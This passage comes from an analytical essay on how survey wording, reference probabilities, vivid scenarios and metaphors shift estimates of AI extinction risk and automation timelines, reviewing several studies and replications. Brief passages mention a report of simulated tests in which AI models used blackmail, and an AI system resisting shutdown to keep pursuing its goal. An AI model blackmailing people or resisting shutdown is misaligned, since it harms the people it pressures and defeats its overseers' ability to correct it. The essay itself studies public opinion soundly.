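The same researchers also gave very different dates for two events that seem almost identical. One group estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other estimated the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

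| Survey | 50% chance of automating all tasks by | 50% chance of automating all occupations by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. If the two events are the same, it is a framing effect, meaning that the way the survey asked the question changed the answers. Concrete examples may have made full automation seem more remote. Before giving a date for all occupations, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, they may have felt that full automation was a long way off.

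The questions also differ in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations". Some may have estimated when companies will adopt the machines, even though both questions told them not to. AI Impacts could test the explanation about examples by asking some people about all occupations first.

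In the same survey, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Everyone saw four examples of such research, and half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI models. The 1,329 answers were practically the same with and without the fifth example. Most AI researchers already know about bias, and the question asked for a priority instead of a probability.

Reversing a question about dates made a large difference to the answers. Half the researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers put that point 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. No story or example can account for the gap, because both questions described the same event. The dates in the table therefore depend on how AI Impacts combined the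 two halves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that this requires fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then aggregating the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. A date such as 2116 depends heavily on the curves, because it is more than 40 years beyond the last date that most people in the fixed-dates half considered.

### Two percent or one in 30 million

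The largest change in estimates of AI risk comes from a survey of the public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated various threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates.

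The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same group ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

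The follow-up changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. People may have learned from the examples what small probabilities mean. The examples may also have worked as anchors, numbers that pull answers toward them even when they are irrelevant. The answer format also changed. A request for a percentage suggests whole numbers from 0 to 100, and entering 1 in 30 million means writing 0.0000033%. With "1 in X", people can make the risk ten times smaller by typing one more zero. Finally, people were answering for a second time, and some may have assumed that the researchers thought their first answers were too high.

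To separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the answer format, researchers could show one group the examples as percentages (0.00033% for lightning) and ask for a percentage. Another group could see only familiar probabilities, such as a die landing on five, and answer in the form "1 in X". New participants would be better than people who had already given an answer.

The institute did run one variation, which its research director, Ezra Karger, described in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They apparently meant that the catastrophe was as unlikely as any example they could be shown, and weren't comparing AI with lightning, so their number depended on which examples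 were on the list.

Neither median is likely to reflect a belief people held before they were asked. Someone who had thought about the question and settled on 2% would not drop to 1 in 30 million after reading about lightning. To show how loosely people use percentages, Karger cited Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. He recalled her telling an interviewer that she was optimistic about the risk of human extinction from AI, and then putting the chance at about 15%.

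The lower figure is also hard to defend as a considered judgment, because it requires a person to be extremely sure of their reasons. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction amounts to about 270 expected deaths, while a 2% chance amounts to 160 million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a tiny probability is suspect when the argument for it is much more likely to be flawed than the event is to happen. Suppose a careful argument puts the risk at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is actually 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, some 300 times higher. Few of the graduates can have had an argument against AI extinction anywhere near this reliable. This doesn't support the 2% figure, which people may have chosen only because it is small and easy to type.

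How AI ranks against other dangers also depends on the question. The college graduates gave extinction from AI and from nuclear war the same median estimate, 2%. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of Americans thought nuclear war was somewhat or very likely to end the human race, and 44% thought so of AI. When Rethink Priorities asked people that year to choose the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. These results don't strictly conflict, because a person can consider both likely and still choose nuclear war, but each result on its own would give a reader a very different impression of how much AI worries people.

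### Whether experts would move as far

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, as of September 2024, the institute had not tried the examples of rare events on experts or superforecasters. So nobody knows whether AI researchers who answer 5% would also lower their estimates to one in several million after seeing them.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this explanation. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number should choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave answers such as 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be clumsy attempts at a minuscule number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of such machines gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who hadn't, although they had presumably had more chances to compare AI with other rare events.

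A counterexample in the public survey weakens the first reason. The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. The last reason may reverse cause and effect, since people who already consider AI dangerous are more likely to spend time thinking about it. The answers of 10% and 50% are better evidence that many researchers think the risk is substantial, although the median could still fall a long way if the people near 5% are unsure what they mean.

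The tournament asked superforecasters for percentages, and their answers on AI extinction by 2100 still differed by a factor of up to 100 billion. Evidently the percentage format didn't stop people who were used to small probabilities from writing them down. Of the 29 AI experts, all but two gave answers between roughly 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The new format would probably change experts' estimates less than the public's, but the drop could still be large. If it lowered the AI experts' estimates by a factor one thousandth as large as the public's, their median would fall 600-fold, from 3% to 1 in 20,000.

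Researchers can test which way of asking produces more accurate estimates by asking about events whose probabilities they know. In 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind with the institute. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats led to more accurate estimates of low probabilities, but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up.

In the interview, Karger demonstrated the method with deaths from bee and wasp stings in the United States. Rodriguez first guessed that the chance was below 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at about 1 in 50,000. An example of a rare event can therefore raise an estimate as well as lower it, and can make it more accurate. Lightning was a helpful comparison because lightning and stings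 both cause accidental deaths outdoors, and Rodriguez could reason that stings probably kill more often, but we can't learn anything about AI from how often lightning kills people.

The "1 in X" format can also mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers who compare a 1 in 500 risk with a 1 in 700 risk may think the second is higher because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests giving a figure in more than one format. A survey could do the same by converting each answer as the person types it. Someone who enters 2% for AI extinction would see "1 in 50", and someone who enters 1 in 30 million would see "0.0000033%". Both could change their answer before submitting it.

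AI Impacts ran its extinction survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, so the 2023 figures are the latest available for its question wordings.

### Three detailed futures for 2030

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts. One of the 18 questions ran to more than three pages and described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress up to the end of 2030. It was about progress, not catastrophe, but unlike the earlier extinction questions, it gave the experts detailed stories.

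Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write a three-minute song as good as one from a major label, and book a family vacation. Household robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the results in November 2025 in *Introducing LEAP*, which originally stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

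A critic soon objected that there was no option for progress slower than "slow", so experts who expected AI to stall still had to choose a future with robots that load dishwashers. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would *best match* reality, so the slow option also covered anything slower. Some panelists thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, but agreed that the published results should mention "best matching".

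That qualification matters because of the conjunction rule. A future in which AI does everything on the rapid list is much less likely than one that resembles the rapid list more than the other two. An expert can sensibly give the first a 2% chance and the second 23%. Readers of the original announcement could easily have taken 23% as the chance of getting all of the prize-worthy novels, compressed research and cancer cures.

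The other objection was that the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back from the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert's best forecast of the vote for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 20% = 33%. Reporting 33% as the expert's probability of rapid progress would overstate that probability by 13 percentage points.

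The institute asked about votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but they can still count the panel's votes and use them to score the forecasts. After the blogger titotal took up the objection, the institute corrected the report and the announcement in early December to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" as the closest match. The correction describes the question accurately, but it doesn't establish what the experts meant by their answers. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted to having read the question as a request for a plain probability, and others probably did the same.

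The critic also suspected that calling such an ambitious future "slow" had made experts expect faster progress. The institute's author agreed that wording could affect answers and wrote that the panel's surveys include tests of framing. Without a second version of this question, nobody can tell how large the effect was. The mechanics shown a shortened fault tree gave too little weight to the causes it left out, and AI experts may have done the same with futures slower than "slow". The institute could test this by giving some panelists a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves after 2025, and seeing how much of the 28% moves to it.

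## Experiments in which people read or hear warnings about AI

Most people in those surveys gave a number without anyone first trying to change their minds. A few researchers have measured the effect of trying, usually with a talk or a few pages of reading. They mostly asked how worried people were or what they thought of AI in general, and rarely asked for a probability.

One exception is a survey at a public talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to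 56.9%. Most (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| Had heard or read about the topic | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

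The remaining person had heard nothing at all about it.

There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may change their answer whenever they see a question a second time. A control group that spent the hour on another subject would show how common that is, but we still couldn't tell how many people gave a higher number because the speaker wanted them to. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced that pressure but not removed it.

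The result is hard to apply to other people because the audience chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Their initial estimates were about three times the 16.2% average that AI Impacts got from AI researchers, though the Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People who would never go to such a talk might respond more strongly or dismiss it. Also, 40 people in the audience answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

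The averages are also less precise than they look, because people chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. A change from 59% to 61% therefore counts as 20 points, while a change from 6% to 19% counts as zero.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, used a similar before-and-after design with news articles and videos. According to its *Paper Summary*, it counted an item as effective if people ranked AI higher among possible causes of human extinction afterward, or mentioned AI when they hadn't before. But people who have just read about AI extinction will naturally think of AI when asked how humanity could die out. In a follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, the median level of concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after an item from *The Economist*. That is a large change, but the study again had no control group.

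### Warnings compared with neutral articles

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans with no background in computer science questions before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. The 97 people in the "Doomsday" group read excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news article about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and a report on simulated tests in which AI models used blackmail. Everyone else read neutral articles about either the language models behind chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Each set came in two versions, one of which described the AI in more human-like terms.

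The table shows how much each group's average changed on three five-point scales.

| Packet | People | Agreement that humans may lose control | Confidence in safety testing | Favorable view of AI's effect on society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
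| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |

The Doomsday group came to see AI as worse for society (from 2.25 to 1.85) and lost confidence in safety testing (from 2.17 to 1.85). Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the answers are ten times more likely if the reading had an effect than if it had none. The factors were about 147,000 for society and 37 for safety testing. Readers of the neutral language-model packets became slightly more positive on both questions, so the gap between them and the Doomsday group was a little over half a point on each.

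On loss of control, the question closest to existential risk, agreement fell in every group because Hou and colleagues used stronger statements after the reading than before it. The fairly mild first set included the claim that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions, while the second included the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell least in the group that read the Doomsday packet, from 3.21 to 3.07, and the Bayes factor of 0.68 for that change is inconclusive.

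The fairest comparison is with the people who read the packets about language models. Their agreement fell by an average of 0.35 points. The gap between them and the Doomsday group was 0.21 points, which by a rough calculation is a little over twice its standard error. So the warnings probably made people somewhat more willing to believe that humans could lose control of AI. But Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, and the gap shrinks to 0.15 if we use only the packet with human-like wording.

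This experiment gives better evidence than the Harvard survey that a warning can change people's views, at least for an hour. It can't show that vividness was responsible, because the Doomsday packet also contained facts, arguments and a famous scientist's opinion that were missing from the other packets. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements, so their answers don't show how much anyone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose.

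### Feeling close to a danger

A story can make people feel that a danger concerns them without changing how likely they think it is or what they want done about it. Two experiments on risks other than AI measured these effects separately.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a program that helps people write a story about their own lives. It asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening that fits them, and suggests phrases while the person continues the story for six or seven minutes. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, one group used the program to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894 people, one group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. For comparison, some people read an expert-written story about the same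 general issue, and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The researchers measured psychological closeness, which is how close a risk feels to oneself. Compared with reading the expert-written story, co-writing one raised closeness by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The second effect means that a random person who co-wrote a story would feel closer to the issue than a random person who read one about 61% of the time. Support for the relevant policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with writing about an unrelated topic, co-writing raised closeness by 0.80 standard deviations, but its effect on support for science funding was only 0.10, which could easily be chance.

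Part of the rise in closeness comes from the task itself. One question was whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them personally, and anyone who had just spent six minutes writing about that would find it hard to say no.

Neither experiment measured how likely participants thought the event was. People can have good reasons to support a policy more strongly without raising their estimate. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance of a satellite attack, and while writing she realizes that she would be unable to pay for food. She now has a reason to want more spending on security, even if her estimate stays at 5%. Many participants described similar realizations, often that they relied on card and phone payments. Similarly, a reader of the Rotterdam story might support stricter rules for AI because the story shows how much depends on freight, and still think it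 very unlikely to happen.

Some people found the details hard to believe. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait ranked second among both the things people praised and the things they complained about. In the second, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person called their story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Average support still rose in the second experiment, and attitudes changed more than in the first, but some people may have become less supportive.

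The other experiment is closer to a test of vividness, because it presented the same futures in two styles. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. One group read about both in a formal report. A second group read letters from an invented person describing life in each future. A third group read letters that seemed to come from their own child and used the child's name, age and location.

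The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 by more than half a point, but support for climate policy hardly changed. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.01 points lower with a stranger's letters than with the report, and 0.05 points lower with the child's. People who read letters were three to four percentage points more likely to donate to a tree-planting charity, but chance could explain the difference. The child's letters were no more effective than the stranger's.

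The parents also rated how likely each future was on a seven-point scale. Those who read a stranger's letters rated the good future 0.42 points less likely than those who read the report, and those who read their child's letters rated it 0.30 points less likely. Neither group rated the bad future significantly more likely than the report's readers did. If this result holds up, telling a story about a future can make it seem less likely while making people care more about those who would live in it. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the good future may have seemed too good to be true because it was presented alongside a terrible one.

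The experiment is weaker evidence about vividness for two other reasons. The letters were mainly meant to make the futures more vivid, but they may not have done so, since people did not find the futures clearly more vivid in the letters than in the report. The analysis also excluded anyone who had not opened both futures, which reduced the sample from 2,422 to 1,654. This left 659 people in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the groups started at about the same size, many more people dropped out of each letter group than out of the report group, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

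### What people already knew

The program for writing personal stories had its largest effects on people who knew little about the issue. Among those with low familiarity with science funding, co-writing raised closeness by 0.55 standard deviations and support by 0.32, compared with reading the expert-written story. Among everyone else, closeness rose by 0.16 and support didn't change. The satellite experiment showed a similar pattern, but the difference was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing.

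Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a story changes attitudes more when people haven't yet made up their minds. This would also explain why attitudes changed more in the satellite experiment than in the science funding experiment. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite issue over the previous two years, and people's political ideology better predicted their views on it. But the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, and the two experiments differed in other ways.

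Newcomers in the Harvard audience also changed their estimates the most. They may have heard a good argument for the first time, or they may have had no firm opinion and gone along with the speaker. The survey results fit both explanations. A better test would give some newcomers a strong argument for AI risk and others a weak one of the same length. If they are weighing what they hear, the weak argument should change their estimates less.

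Another problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone surprised by the talk may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have before it.

The result for experts comes from ten people who called themselves experts, two of whom lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to follow the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models learn human values from human writing. But if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who had read a great deal (22%), there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that experts respond differently from other well-informed people.

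Among AI specialists, those who know the arguments tend to be more worried. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The survey also asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who said they knew this concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

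Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who knew these terms and were far more worried than the rest, so they could account for much of the pattern. The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. In the Harvard audience, people who knew more about the topic did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates before the talk.

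### A vivid story or a sober argument

Field's survey included an experiment that comes close to comparing a scenario with an abstract argument. Each specialist read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid and emotional account of the near future
- a summary of the case for worry by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook
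- part of Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that mostly concerns other technologies
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither superhuman AI nor extinction

Before and after reading, people rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly overall, with no significant difference between the texts. People found Russell's text the most convincing. One respondent complained about "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", but Field doesn't say which text they had read.

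The experiment was too small to show that experts have firm worldviews that are hard to change, which is how Field interprets the similar reactions. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Two groups of that size would need final answers about one point apart on the five-point scale for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing how much each person's answers changed would help, but the experiment could still easily have missed an effect as large as the half-point difference between the Doomsday and neutral packets. Even if Russell's text had clearly been the most persuasive, we would not know whether readers were responding to his argument, his reputation or his calmer style.

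Hou and colleagues did keep the content fixed and used much larger groups, but they varied human-like wording instead of vividness. One version of a sentence said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made no clear difference to any of the 13 outcomes when the researchers combined the two technologies. For loss of control, the answers were about seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had one. Human-like language can make it easier to picture a machine as a villain, but these articles were neutral and had no villain or plot, so the result may not apply to a story like the Rotterdam one.

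No published experiment appears to have given people the same argument about AI catastrophe and varied only the detail or vividness of an accompanying scenario. A fairly simple experiment could do this with three groups. The first would read only the abstract argument, the second would also read a plain list of events in a scenario, and the third would read the argument and the same events told as a gripping story. Comparing the first two groups' estimates of the risk would show the effect of adding the scenario, and comparing the last two would show the effect of telling it vividly.

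The main difficulty would be recruiting enough participants. In the AI Impacts survey, individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. If answers varied that much, each group would need about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between the averages. The researchers could also ask how close the danger feels and what governments should do about it, since the experiments on satellites and climate suggest that these answers and the risk estimates need not change together.

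### Concern about present harms

Critics of existential-risk stories often say they distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five, with short introductions, about either AI catastrophes, AI's present harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would read alike.

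The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but rated the harms 0.36 points more likely. Neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and neither appeared in the third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

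These results are good evidence that worrying about one kind of harm doesn't automatically reduce a person's worry about another. They are less informative about how probable people think the harms are. The capability question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" an outcome, so someone could give a high rating without expecting the outcome to happen. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might also mix likelihood with impact, and they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. They chart how likely each group in the third experiment thought a catastrophe was, but they don't state in the text how much the headlines about catastrophe changed that rating.

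People can also raise both ratings at once, whereas a government that hires ten AI specialists has to decide what each will work on. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle whether stories about extinction affect funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make existing harms less visible.

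Warnings about present harms may be more likely to get people to act than warnings about existential risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

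Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for a foundation that campaigns on AI risk, conclude that concrete messages motivate people more than abstract ones. But the messages they compared described different dangers, and a message about losing your job differs from one about extinction in more than concreteness. One of the messages that did worst was a small personal story, in which a chatbot therapist leaves someone unsure of what is real. This kind of test also forces people to pick a worst message from every set. The study had no group that saw no messages, so warnings about extinction might still make people more willing to act than no warning at all.

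## What analogies and metaphors do to beliefs

Many warnings about AI use a comparison instead of a story. Writers liken advanced AI to nuclear weapons, an alien species landing on Earth, or a chess opponent nobody can beat. We can't use the conjunction rule to judge whether people give these comparisons too much weight, because a comparison isn't a list of events that all have to happen. To judge that, we first need to know what the writer means by the comparison.

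In an influential paper, *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that an analogy carries over the relations between things but few of their individual properties. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system claims that electrons go around the nucleus as planets go around the sun, but doesn't claim that the nucleus is hot or yellow. Gentner also proposed that people prefer to carry over relations that fit together, such as a chain of causes, rather than isolated ones.

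Two things can look alike without sharing the relations that matter, or the reverse. A warehouse robot may look like a robot soldier from a film, but it only moves boxes. The Rotterdam freight system looks nothing like the soldier, but the two share something more important if the soldier fights its makers because they want to switch it off. Each resists shutdown because it would then be unable to reach its goal. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, argue that people line up two things in the same way whether they are judging an analogy or an ordinary resemblance. If so, a reader may not notice which kind of similarity persuaded them.

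### A chess game against a much stronger player

A novice who plays a chess champion can be almost certain of losing without knowing how. The loss is far easier to predict than the champion's moves because many different sequences of moves lead to it. Under the standard rating formula, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the gap in rating points and a draw counts as half a win. For a gap of 1,000 points, that is about 0.3%. If the novice could guess each of the champion's next 30 moves with 50% accuracy, which is generous, the chance of guessing all of them would be 0.5³⁰, or about 1 in a billion.

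The analogy is a good reply to anyone who won't believe AI could defeat us unless they are told how, because the novice could doubt the champion for the same reason and would still lose.

The analogy gives no probability that such an opponent will exist or be hostile, however. To estimate the risk of losing control to a superhuman AI system that opposes us, we can multiply three numbers:

P(it exists) × P(it opposes us, if it exists) × P(it wins, if it opposes us)

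The chess analogy is relevant only to the last of the three numbers. In a chess game, the champion is already sitting at the board, and the rules make the two players opponents. Suppose a reader puts the three numbers at 30%, 20% and 50%, for a total risk of 3%. If the reader raises the last number to 95% because of the analogy, the total should rise to 5.7%. A reader who concludes that catastrophe is nearly certain has also taken from the analogy the assumption that the opponent exists.

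Even the last number is uncertain. Chess players start with equal forces, but people would start out controlling the power stations, the money and the off switch. A champion playing without a queen and both rooks could lose to a decent club player. On the other hand, chess has fixed rules, and a superhuman system might find moves in the real world that nobody knew were possible. The 0.3% also comes from a formula that people have checked against a huge number of games, and there is no such record for conflicts between people and superhuman machines.

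A different comparison shows why we can't infer hostility from skill alone. Someone with no legal training can predict that a brilliant lawyer will negotiate a contract that favors the lawyer's client, without predicting a single clause. Whether the contract is good for you depends on whether the lawyer works for you or for the other side. Similarly, to judge whether skilled AI systems would help or harm us, we need evidence about what goals they will have.

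### Crime as a beast or a virus

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, usually without spelling out which relations they share. In the best-known test of whether metaphors change people's judgments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

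Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone wanted to capture the beast and then kill or cage it, and everyone wanted to find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading. If people carry these relations over to crime, the beast should lead to more support for police and prisons, and the virus to more support for social reforms such as better schools. Four online experiments followed, with these results:

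| Where the metaphor appeared | What people did | Beast | Virus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throughout the report | Proposed enforcement | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | Proposed enforcement | 71% | 54% |
| Only in a synonym task before the report | Proposed enforcement | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence | Chose to look into police or prisons | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence | Chose to look into police or prisons | 31% | 36% |

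The synonym task suggests that the word "beast" influences people only if they read it as a description of crime, and that having the word in mind isn't enough. The last row suggests that a metaphor works by influencing how people understand what they read next, so it has no effect if it comes at the end. Few people thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment, only 3% named it, and most pointed to the crime statistics.

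In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four similar experiments and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They added a version in which crime was just "a problem". The original one-word version also contained other metaphors that fit both an illness and an attack, such as "defense systems have weakened", so they wrote a version without those. The first three experiments had about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026. On a scale from 0 (all reform) to 2 (all enforcement), the averages in the fourth were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

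In the two experiments that asked for people's views before and after they read the report, support for enforcement rose whatever the wording. In the American experiment, it went from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues concluded that reading about crime was enough to cause the rise. But the earlier question was about the ten largest US cities and the later one was about Addison, so people may just have thought that a city with fast-rising crime needs more police.

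Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that Steen's team should have counted one of the five possible answers as reform, not enforcement. That answer was to start neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach. People had rated it slightly closer to enforcement in 2011, but in the new paper they rated it closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined part of Steen's data with a new experiment. When they counted the answer as enforcement, readers of the *virus* version seemed keener on enforcement, the opposite of the original finding. When they counted it as reform, 34.0% of *beast* readers and 29.6% of *virus* readers favored enforcement. They had a reason for the change, but the result is weak evidence for either team because its direction depends on how one ambiguous answer is classified.

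Their other new experiment avoids this problem, because its 521 participants chose between just two options, more street patrols and better education. Among the beast readers, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus readers. If the metaphor made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The 7.6-point gap is less than half as large as the 17- and 18-point gaps in 2011. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points in the new experiment, nearly three times as much, although the original article had said that a single metaphor could divide people more than party politics does.

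Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and got inconclusive results. They found the expected effect when they left out answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally, but it was not statistically significant when they included those answers, as the original researchers had. They had planned for a medium-sized effect. If the true effect is as small as in the experiment with two choices, a study needs about 970 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Steen's largest experiment had enough people in total but divided them among six versions of the report.

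### How much metaphors persuade

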